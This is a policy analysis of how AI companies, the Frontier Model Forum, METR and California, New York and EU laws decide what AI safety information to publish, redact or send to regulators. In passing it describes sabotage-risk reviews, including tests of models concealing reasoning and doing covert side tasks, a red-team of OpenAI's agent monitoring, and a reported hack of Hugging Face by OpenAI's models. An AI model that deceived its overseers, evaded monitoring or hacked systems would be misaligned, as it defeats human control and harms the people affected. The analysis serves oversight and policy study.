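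If a developer leaves out the model's name only when the results are bad, readers can also learn from the omission. For example, if it names the model in nine reports but not in the tenth, they can guess that the tenth had bad results.

Some experts told the Forum that developers should publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The details are less hazardous if the claim is true, and outsiders need them to check it. When a model crosses a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is sensible for any single report, but it leaves outsiders with the least evidence about the most dangerous models. For those models, outsiders most need to check the claim that the safeguards work.

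The guidelines allow wider sharing of a specific vulnerability once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period (the Forum suggests 12 months). That is far shorter than the ten-year default that the Task Force proposed for CUI. But the Forum does not require this wider sharing, and it suggests no end date for anything else in the private tier. A deadline puts some pressure on developers to fix flaws, though disclosing a flaw that still works after a year could be dangerous.

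### Caution as the default

Under the guidelines, information should be shared more widely only when there is "high confidence" that doing so will not create a hazard. These hazards include what the Forum calls "attention hazards", which arise when a report draws attention to a way of misusing AI.

Under President Obama's CUI order, by contrast, agencies do not designate information as CUI when there is significant doubt about whether they should. The Forum's rule is easier to defend in biology than in most fields, because nobody can take back a published method for making a pathogen more dangerous. But a developer can rarely be highly confident that a technical detail would help no one. It may also have commercial reasons to keep the detail private, and the rule gives it a respectable reason to do so in every doubtful case.

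The experts disagreed most openly about elicitation, the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance, such as giving it extra training or connecting it to software tools. Readers need to know which techniques the testers used because a low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out.

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, objected in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's evidence on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could conceal its reasoning "does not rely on strong elicitation methods". METR could not have raised this objection without knowing which methods Anthropic had used.

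Many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, partly so that others could reproduce the results. The argument against publication is that the same methods could help someone misuse a model. The Forum found too little consensus for publication and put the methods in the trusted tier. Disagreement alone was enough to restrict them, an outcome the Forum's precautionary rule encourages. The Forum suggested that developers could still publish the number of hours they spent, or general principles such as letting the model use tools. The number of hours is useful but does not show whether the testers spent them well.

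### The sharing agreement of March 2025

The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of frontier models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, whatever they share must concern one of these subjects:

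- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in models, including "jailbreaks", which are ways to bypass a model's safeguards
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them, and the people behind those attempts
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting autonomously

The agreement also limits what recipients can do with the information. It lists nine uses:

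- detecting threats
- developing models more safely
- preparing for incidents
- evaluating models
- improving safeguards
- safety research
- writing internal safety policies
- monitoring systems for misuse
- finding flaws in the recipient's own systems

If OpenAI told Anthropic about a new jailbreak, Anthropic could train its models to resist it but could not use the information in a sales pitch about weaknesses in OpenAI's products.

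Limits on how a finding may be used are worth adding to limits on who may see it, because a company may be willing to help a rival with safety but not with anything else. But limits on use are hard to enforce. Once engineers know how a rival's model fails, it is difficult to show that this knowledge did not influence their other work.

The agreement is arguably compatible with the Forum's own tiers. Specific vulnerabilities belong in tier 3, which is supposed to be closed to the trusted networks of tier 2, and those networks include other developers. But the tiers allow private sharing with people who need to know about a vulnerability to make a decision, and a jailbreak that might also work on a rival's model would arguably qualify. A developer therefore has to decide who needs a piece of information, because the tier alone doesn't determine who should receive it.

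In May 2026 the Forum called the results of the first year "promising". It reported that shared information had led to concrete improvements in safety and security at member firms and had helped produce resources for dealing with misuse. It did not give an example or say how many items the companies had shared. Some secrecy about individual flaws is reasonable, but a count would reveal very little to an attacker, and without one it is hard to tell how much the companies use the exchange.

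The agreement does not include governments, academics, independent testers or any Chinese developer. Some other developers with published safety policies are also outside it, such as xAI and G42, whose policies are in METR's collection. The Forum plans to admit other frontier AI companies and to explore sharing information with governments.

The Forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting. If telling the group about a problem triggered a duty to tell a regulator, companies would say less. Carter Morris of DHS used similar reasoning when he defended the old markings that companies trusted. But the Forum would leave many near misses to voluntary channels, so regulators might not learn how often they happen.

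### What the companies promise

Each of the largest developers has a safety framework, a published policy on how it tests for serious risks and what it will do about them. The developers make different promises about disclosure in these frameworks.

Under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to issue risk reports every three to six months that include its threat models, evidence, safeguards and analysis, according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company also promises to "work towards" comprehensive, public review of those reports by outsiders, which is weaker than promising to obtain it.

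Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board and can request an outside review. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust did not request one for the August 2026 report and argues that it should next time. METR reviewed two sections of that report without a request from the trust.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework promises to publish test results and the reasoning behind the release with each frontier model, though the company may redact or summarize this material to protect intellectual property or safety. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is most specific about disclosure to governments. The company aims to inform the appropriate authorities if a model reaches one of its critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Laws in California, New York and the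 EU now set conditions on what companies can withhold, and the US government can see some models before release.

Companies often publish a conclusion and restrict the details. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first. The public therefore learned the risk level, which is roughly what the Forum recommends for biology.

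Companies sometimes publish embarrassing details. Anthropic's August report disclosed that contractors had 133 million chats with its models while filters against biological weapons were off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a footnote in which the company admits that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

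Anthropic used a model to search the chats, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to elicit harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic could have redacted all of this on security grounds, but it published the gap, apparently after closing it, as the Forum's rule on vulnerabilities would allow.

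### A reviewer who reads the unredacted text

Readers cannot judge a redaction without knowing what was removed. Anthropic has partly addressed this by showing METR the unredacted text of some of its reports and inviting METR to comment publicly on the redactions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons for the redactions were accurate, whether it had reasonably balanced confidentiality against the public's interest, and whether the redacted text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

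Anthropic had removed details of how it trained its models and filtered their training data, how its models differed from one another, and how its internal research was going. It said it did this to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the removed text fell into those categories, and thought publishing it would have brought little benefit to safety or transparency, or even done harm.

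METR asked for one change. Anthropic had redacted its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and METR considered that evidence important to its own conclusions. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic publicly summarized the type of evidence it had shared but kept the figures private. Such a summary reveals little to competitors but shows readers where the argument depends on evidence they cannot see.

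The March 2026 review examined five redactions in the report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labeled four of them "intellectual property protection". METR found that one of these four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth to "public safety reasons", and METR thought "public safety and operational security reasons" would be more accurate. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and would not much improve public understanding, but that some information in one passage could have been public with little downside.

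These are small complaints, but only someone who had read the passages could have made them. They also show that an honest company can mislabel a passage it has good reason to withhold.

### Where redaction reviews fall short

A company can also leave information out of a report entirely, without the visible gap that a redaction leaves. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to omit what it had told METR in private correspondence.

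Some of those omissions mattered to METR's analysis. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power, and told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. A basic human check suggested that the unscanned tasks were no more worrying than the rest. Anthropic also told METR about flaws in a test of how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. METR published both facts in its review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers another report, from February 2026, found no specific redactions to assess, though METR again drew on nonpublic evidence.

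The public wording can also differ from the private wording. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

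Anthropic's public sentence was defensible because the company also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But a reader could have taken "not yet" to mean 1.3. The difference mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of July 15 had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

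### When the company redacts the reviewer

In the 2025 and March 2026 cases, Anthropic redacted its own reports and METR commented. In later reviews, Anthropic could also redact what METR wrote:

| METR publication | Anthropic's power over METR's text | Redactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | Could redact any part or veto publication | None |
| Assessment of how fast AI is accelerating research, November 2026 | Could redact nonpublic information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

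Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback and none to their conclusions. They expected later engagements to have different terms. A veto can affect a review even if it is never used, because a reviewer might soften a criticism to avoid it, and readers could not tell.

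The November assessment had better terms but many more redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted text and whether METR's findings depended significantly on that text. METR could also freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

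Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason could be commercial, because a company does not want to help its competitors, or it could be safety, because information that speeds up AI progress is an information hazard if rapid progress is dangerous. The statement does not show how much weight Anthropic gave to each.

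METR acknowledges that much of the evidence redacted from the assessment had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts who might interpret it differently cannot see it and have to rely on METR's reading.

OpenAI has also reviewed METR's work before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what the public version of its GPT-5 evaluation left out: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and considered OpenAI's review reasonable for a public document that was not meant as formal oversight.

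METR appears to have reviewed risk reports from only one company so far, since every such review on its list of publications covers an Anthropic report. The list includes other kinds of work on OpenAI, such as a three-week exercise in October 2026 in which a METR employee and a colleague from another organization found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. It includes no evaluation of a Google DeepMind model or report, though other outside testers may have done that work.

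### Announcing a finding without the method

Anthropic and OpenAI went further than redaction in their joint statement of December 5, 2026 on weaknesses in cryptography, announcing that a finding existed but withholding nearly everything else about it.

The public learned that the weaknesses did not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, and that organizations should move to those standards faster. The companies withheld their methods and what Anthropic called their "exact discovery timelines", perhaps because a date could help others work out how capable a model has to be to find the same weaknesses.

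Announcing a weakness without the method gives defenders a reason to act, but it also tells attackers that there is something to find. The companies probably accepted this risk because replacing cryptography takes a long time and because each had found weaknesses independently, so others might too. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, since withholding a method would achieve little if anyone could ask a model to find it again.

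The partial disclosure also caused problems. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes a week of speculation before the companies' statement, when people worried that two of the most widely used types of encryption had failed and that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The US government had referred to the discoveries on December 2, so the companies' statement was partly an attempt to repair that vaguer disclosure.

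An earlier Anthropic paper added to the confusion. It described theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, including one that the National Security Agency still plans to use, and the joint statement had to explain that the new findings were unrelated to that paper. Anthropic could publish the earlier work even though organizations were adopting the algorithms, because the weaknesses were not serious enough for anyone to stop using them. A finding's tier therefore seems to depend on its severity as well as on whether anyone uses the affected system.

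Withholding a method also makes a finding harder to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, discusses the two attacks Anthropic published in July. The attack on the signature scheme ran within hours against a weaker version, so anyone with the code could confirm it worked. The attack on the cipher was only a speedup, and checking it required more expert judgment.

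According to Johnson, neither the companies nor the government has said whether the weaknesses in the December findings break anything completely. If they do, the companies could demonstrate the attack without revealing how it works, for example by recovering a secret key that an outsider had chosen, but this would reveal which algorithm was vulnerable. Trusted governments can do some of the checking instead. The Record reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

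The statement gives no date for publishing the methods. The Forum's two conditions for sharing a vulnerability more widely would be hard to apply here, because Anthropic and OpenAI can move only their own systems to newer cryptography. Twelve months might be too short for organizations with old equipment, and waiting until the last vulnerable system is fixed could mean waiting indefinitely.

### Do the tiers match?

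The companies have overlapping practices but no common set of tiers. The Forum classifies information by audience, while Anthropic labels its redactions by reason. A reader cannot tell from the label "intellectual property protection" whether a regulator, a rival or an outside tester could see the passage.

The right tier for a threat model also depends on its subject. The Forum would keep a full threat model for a biological attack within trusted networks, while Anthropic publicly described eight ways Opus 4.6 might contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Both choices are reasonable, because a plan for releasing a pathogen helps an attacker more than a description of how an AI model might sabotage research.

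The Forum's biology guidelines also do not cover some of the most contested information, such as evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research. This evidence does not show anyone how to make a weapon, but it could help rival developers, and governments have an obvious interest in it.

### Who can challenge a decision?

Unlike the CUI rule, the Forum's guidelines include no procedure for disputing the tier a company has assigned to a particular finding, though the Forum invites discussion of the tiers in general. METR can criticize Anthropic's redactions and sometimes gets them changed, but it has no one to appeal to if Anthropic disagrees.

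On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's November assessment and requested the full text. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

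Anthropic refused. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote for the company on December 4 that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off" that Anthropic continued to assess.

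Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction between publication and confidential disclosure is sound. Members of Parliament do not build AI models, so showing them the evidence would not in itself help a competitor. The evidence could still leak, and every additional reader adds to that risk. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

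The risk of a leak is a reason to control how the committee reads the report, for example by letting members read it only in a supervised room, without making copies. It is a weaker reason to refuse the committee access, since Anthropic has already trusted METR with the same information.

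## What AI disclosure laws keep confidential in California, New York and the EU

Byrne wanted Anthropic to show his committee the redacted findings without publishing them. Laws in California, New York and the European Union also distinguish publication from private disclosure. The two states mainly require developers to publish documents and let them redact some passages. The EU expects developers to send a regulator almost everything and lets them publish less.

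### Which laws apply in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's client alert *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later, on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators. She signed those changes on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes them as largely aligning the act with California's law.

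In the EU, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. These dates come from *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a website about the law. Much of the detail is in the Code of Practice. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show another way that it complies with the act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

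No federal statute overrides the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of federal attempts to override them without one. An executive order in December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement asserting that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws. Federal pressure may have an effect even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and the AI developer xAI.

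Congress could go further by passing the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. The bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas, which include most of what SB 53 covers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have overridden state laws for three years.

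In November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed letting states keep any law that is more protective than the federal one. This test would be hard to apply to confidentiality, because a law that makes companies publish more gives the public better information but may help attackers. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### What California developers publish

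SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

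A large developer must publish two kinds of document:

- A framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects unreleased models from theft, uses outside testers and responds to incidents. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
- A transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. This must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

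Because the law requires only summaries, a company can leave out the details of a test without redacting anything. But the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. An omission that reversed the meaning of a result might break this rule, but a vague summary probably would not.

A company can redact text only if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

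Anthropic voluntarily gives reasons for its redactions, and METR found that one labeled "intellectual property protection" was only commercially sensitive. In a document required by SB 53, such a redaction could be illegal, because commercial sensitivity is not one of the permitted grounds. Much commercially sensitive information may still be redactable as a trade secret, since US law generally protects information that is valuable because others lack it and that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. However, an unflattering test result is not a trade secret merely because customers would dislike it.

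Nobody outside the company routinely checks these redactions. SB 53 does not require developers to send the state unredacted copies of what they publish, so officials read the same redacted versions as everyone else. A document with an unjustified redaction arguably violates the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the five-year rule should preserve the evidence. But only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the attorney general would first have to suspect that a redaction was unjustified.

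Martinez (2025) points out that developers often license material from third parties under non-disclosure agreements, and that SB 53 allows redactions only in published documents. The law's trade secrets ground for redaction covers only the developer's own secrets. If a testing firm's confidential questions appeared in a transparency report, the developer might have no valid ground for redacting them, unless they were dangerous or another law protected them. The easiest solution would be to leave them out of the summary.

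### What only California officials see

Developers send some documents to California's Office of Emergency Services without having to publish them. Large developers must send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

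The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model or a loss of control over one counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts even without actual harm, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

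Incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's counterpart to FOIA. So are reports from employees who use the law's whistleblower protections. The legislature reasoned that releasing this information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

That is a good reason to withhold some of the information for some time, but the exemption is much broader. It covers whole reports and has no end date, so the office could refuse to release even the date of an incident years after the developer had fixed the problem. Under FOIA, a federal agency would have to release any parts of a report it could reasonably separate from the exempt ones.

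Confidentiality might still make the reports more useful, because a company that feared publicity could comply with the law and say very little. The law requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

Starting January 1, 2027, the office must report anonymized, combined information about incidents each year. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Anonymity may be hard to preserve because so few companies train frontier models. If only one incident occurs in a year, almost any useful detail could identify the company.

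Under the whistleblower rules, a developer cannot use a contract to stop employees who work on safety incidents from reporting a violation of the transparency rules to the attorney general or a federal authority. An employee who reasonably believed that a redaction hid a violation could report it. This may be the best check on redactions, because the employee can know what was redacted.

California officials can pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. This provision does not mention internal-use assessments or foreign governments.

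The state exemption in SB 53 would not protect a copy that California sent to a federal agency. A journalist could request that copy under FOIA, and FOIA's Exemption 3 covers only information that a federal statute protects. To withhold the copy, the agency would need another exemption, such as the one for confidential commercial information.

### How New York's law differs

New York copied much of California's law almost word for word, including the main definitions, the two published documents and the rules on redaction. The differences are in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which contains the changes Hochul negotiated.

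Developers will have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their major owners, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed.

New York's office will have more freedom than California officials to share what it receives. It can send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include other states and perhaps foreign regulators. California requires its officials to consider the risks to trade secrets and security, while New York leaves this to the office's discretion.

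The office can also write rules that require developers to report or publish more, and the act gives submitting safety frameworks to the office as an example. A rule that required unredacted frameworks would let officials check redactions without first having to suspect a violation.

The exemption from New York's public-records law appears to contain a drafting error. It covers assessments of internal-use risk that companies submit under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. The mistake probably comes from adapting California's law, which puts the publication duties and the internal-use duty in the same section.

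A requester could therefore argue that the summaries are not exempt. But a court might well decide that the legislature clearly intended to exempt them, since the act elsewhere calls for companies to submit them "confidentially". New York also exempts any report that the office sends to another governmental entity so, read literally, the law could protect a summary once the office forwards it. The legislature could fix this by changing one section number.

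New York's law has no whistleblower protections of its own. Its maximum penalty is higher than California's, at $3 million for repeat violations, but here too only the attorney general can sue over redactions. The first annual report on incidents is due in 2028.

### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's Code of Practice gives the regulator much more than either state law does. The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, requires companies that sign it to give the office their complete safety framework within five business days of approving it. By the time a model goes on the market, they must also supply a Model Report, which includes:

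- a detailed justification for judging the model's risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which this judgment would no longer hold
- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, and how the testers elicited the model's best performance
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- all safety and security measures, including the limitations of the safety measures
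- a high-level description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including its use of other AI models

The Frontier Model Forum's experts could not agree to publish elicitation methods. The development plans overlap with the evidence on AI-accelerated research that Anthropic refused to show Byrne's committee, though a high-level description would not necessarily include METR's figures. The AI Office can also request more random samples and a detailed description of the model's architecture.

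The random samples are particularly useful because they let officials interpret the test for themselves. A company that chooses its own examples can make a test look more reassuring than it was, and even an honest summary contains the company's interpretation.

The code makes a few exceptions. A company can redact its Model Report where a national security law requires it, so an American developer could comply with both US secrecy law and the code. A company needs to include outside evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. The AI Office can let a company that is acting in good faith submit the full report up to 15 business days late, if the company provides an interim version without delay.

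The public may get much less, because companies must publish summaries of the framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, the code's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. A published Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and of the safety and security measures. The company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine those measures.

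The code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the company will probably decide first. It does not require publication for a model that meets its criteria for being at least as safe as a suitable reference model. This exception is sensible if the comparison is sound, but outsiders may not have enough information to check the comparison.

Unlike the state laws, the code does not require companies to describe or justify what they remove. The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report and ask about a suspicious omission, but a reader can do neither.

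### Article 78 of the AI Act

EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 78* sets out how officials must treat the information they receive. The code confirms that the article covers what companies send to the AI Office. As adopted in 2024, it requires everyone involved in applying the act to respect confidentiality, in particular to protect:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
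- inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

Exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive limit the protection for business secrets. They allow some disclosures for purposes such as journalism or exposing wrongdoing in the public interest.

Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. Neither state law has a similar deletion rule. Deletion reduces the risk of a leak but does not make the information public, so someone who later wanted to know what the AI Office had been told might have to ask the company, which must keep its main documentation on a model for at least ten years after release.

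Article 78 also differs from the state laws by not exempting any type of report from public records requests. The EU's general access law, Regulation 1049/2001, gives citizens and residents a right to request documents from the Commission. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A requester can ask it to reconsider a refusal, and then go to the EU's courts or the European Ombudsman. A request for a Model Report would face strong objections, but the requester could argue that the public interest outweighs them, whereas California's exemption does not require the public interest to be considered.

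National authorities and the Commission can exchange information and issue warnings despite the confidentiality duties in Article 78 of the EU AI Act. They can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without such an agreement, Article 78 would not clearly permit the AI Office to show an American agency a report about an American company's model.

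### The EU's own document labels

The AI Act does not create a label for AI safety information, but EU institutions have used their own markings for sensitive unclassified documents. The Commission has used "SENSITIVE", sometimes with a further marking that limits distribution, while the Council, which represents national governments, has used "LIMITE". A LIMITE document can circulate within EU institutions and national governments but is not for general release. The marking does not by itself justify refusing a request for access, just as a CUI marking does not by itself justify refusing a FOIA request.

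In March 2022 the Commission proposed a regulation to give all EU institutions common information-security rules. Unclassified information would fall into three categories: public use, normal and sensitive non-classified. The regulation would have addressed much the same problem as CUI, though the EU had far fewer labels to replace. Three years later, the European Parliament and the Council had not adopted it.

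### The three laws compared

The table treats the EU's act and code together and describes New York's law as it will apply from January 2027.

| | California | New York | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public version | Safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarizes risk assessments | Same | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
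| Regulator's version | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk, but not the full text of published documents | Same, plus a statement of ownership; the office can require more | Full framework and Model Report, incident reports, and further details on request |
| Grounds for withholding from the public | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, federal or state law | Same | Protecting safety and security measures, or sensitive commercial information |
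| Must the company explain what it withheld? | Yes, as far as possible | Yes, as far as possible | No |
| Expiry | None; the company keeps unredacted text for five years | Same | None; officials delete data they no longer need |
| Challenge | No procedure for outsiders; the attorney general can sue | Same | No procedure in Article 78 or the code; people can use the general access law |
| Onward sharing | Incident and whistleblower reports can go to the legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies | Incident reports and internal-use summaries can go to other governmental entities | EU authorities can share with each other, and with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements |

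None of the three laws has a rule like the CUI one that lets anyone with authorized access challenge a marking, and none sets a date when a withheld passage must become public. Under all three, the company decides first what the public can see, though embarrassment is not a valid ground for withholding.

### Redacting one report for all three

Suppose that a developer has written a full report on a new model and wants to use it everywhere. The laws would treat some passages differently:

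| Passage | Public version in California and New York | Public version in the EU | AI Office's copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A jailbreak that still works | Can redact, with an explanation | Can remove | Must leave in |
| Plans for a future product | Can redact only if they are a trade secret or another ground applies | Can remove if commercially sensitive | Must leave in |
| An outside tester's confidential questions | No clear ground, unless they are dangerous or another law protects them | Can remove if commercially sensitive | Can omit from the tester's own report if an existing agreement requires it |
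| A result that US national security law keeps secret | Can redact | US law would still prohibit publication | Can redact |
| An admission that staff ignored a warning | No ground for redaction | No ground for removal | Must leave in |

The developer could usually publish one version of its report for all three jurisdictions and send the AI Office a fuller one. The EU allows companies to remove sensitive commercial information but does not require them to, so a report redacted to the states' stricter standard should normally be acceptable in Europe too if it covers what the code requires.

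California and New York allow redactions to comply with "federal or state law", which does not include European law. If EU privacy rules protected a victim's details, a developer would have to find another ground for redacting them in California. It could usually avoid the problem by leaving the details out of its summary.

### Reporting one incident to all three

Incident reports are harder to standardize, because the laws disagree about what counts as an incident. The EU code covers a wider range of harm and sets deadlines according to its type:

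| Incident | California | New York | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, if it meets the state's definition | 72 hours, if it meets the state's definition | 2 days |
| Theft of a model that injures nobody | Normally no report | Normally no report | 5 days |
| A person dies after a developer loses control of a model | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |
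| A model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but causes no harm | 15 days, if catastrophic risk has materially increased | 72 hours, on the same condition | No specific deadline |

The EU deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident. The company can leave the cause out of its first report but must explain it in the final report, which is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. Companies can redact incident reports only as far as other EU laws require.

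The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 shows how much reporting duties depend on the definitions. Under the code, a serious cybersecurity breach like this would probably have to be reported within five days. In California, a hack that injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage would have to be reported only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

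Both states have tried to prevent duplicate reporting within the United States. Each can designate a federal reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as its own, and a developer that meets the federal standard does not have to follow the state's procedure. New York would still require a copy of each report. Neither state can designate European rules this way.

If thieves stole a model without hurting anyone, the AI Office could therefore learn of the theft within days, while officials in California, where the developer might be based, received no report. The AI Office could send them a confidential account only under an agreement that satisfied Article 78. It is unclear whether a state emergency office would count as a foreign regulatory authority for this purpose.

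## The US government's confidential review of new AI models

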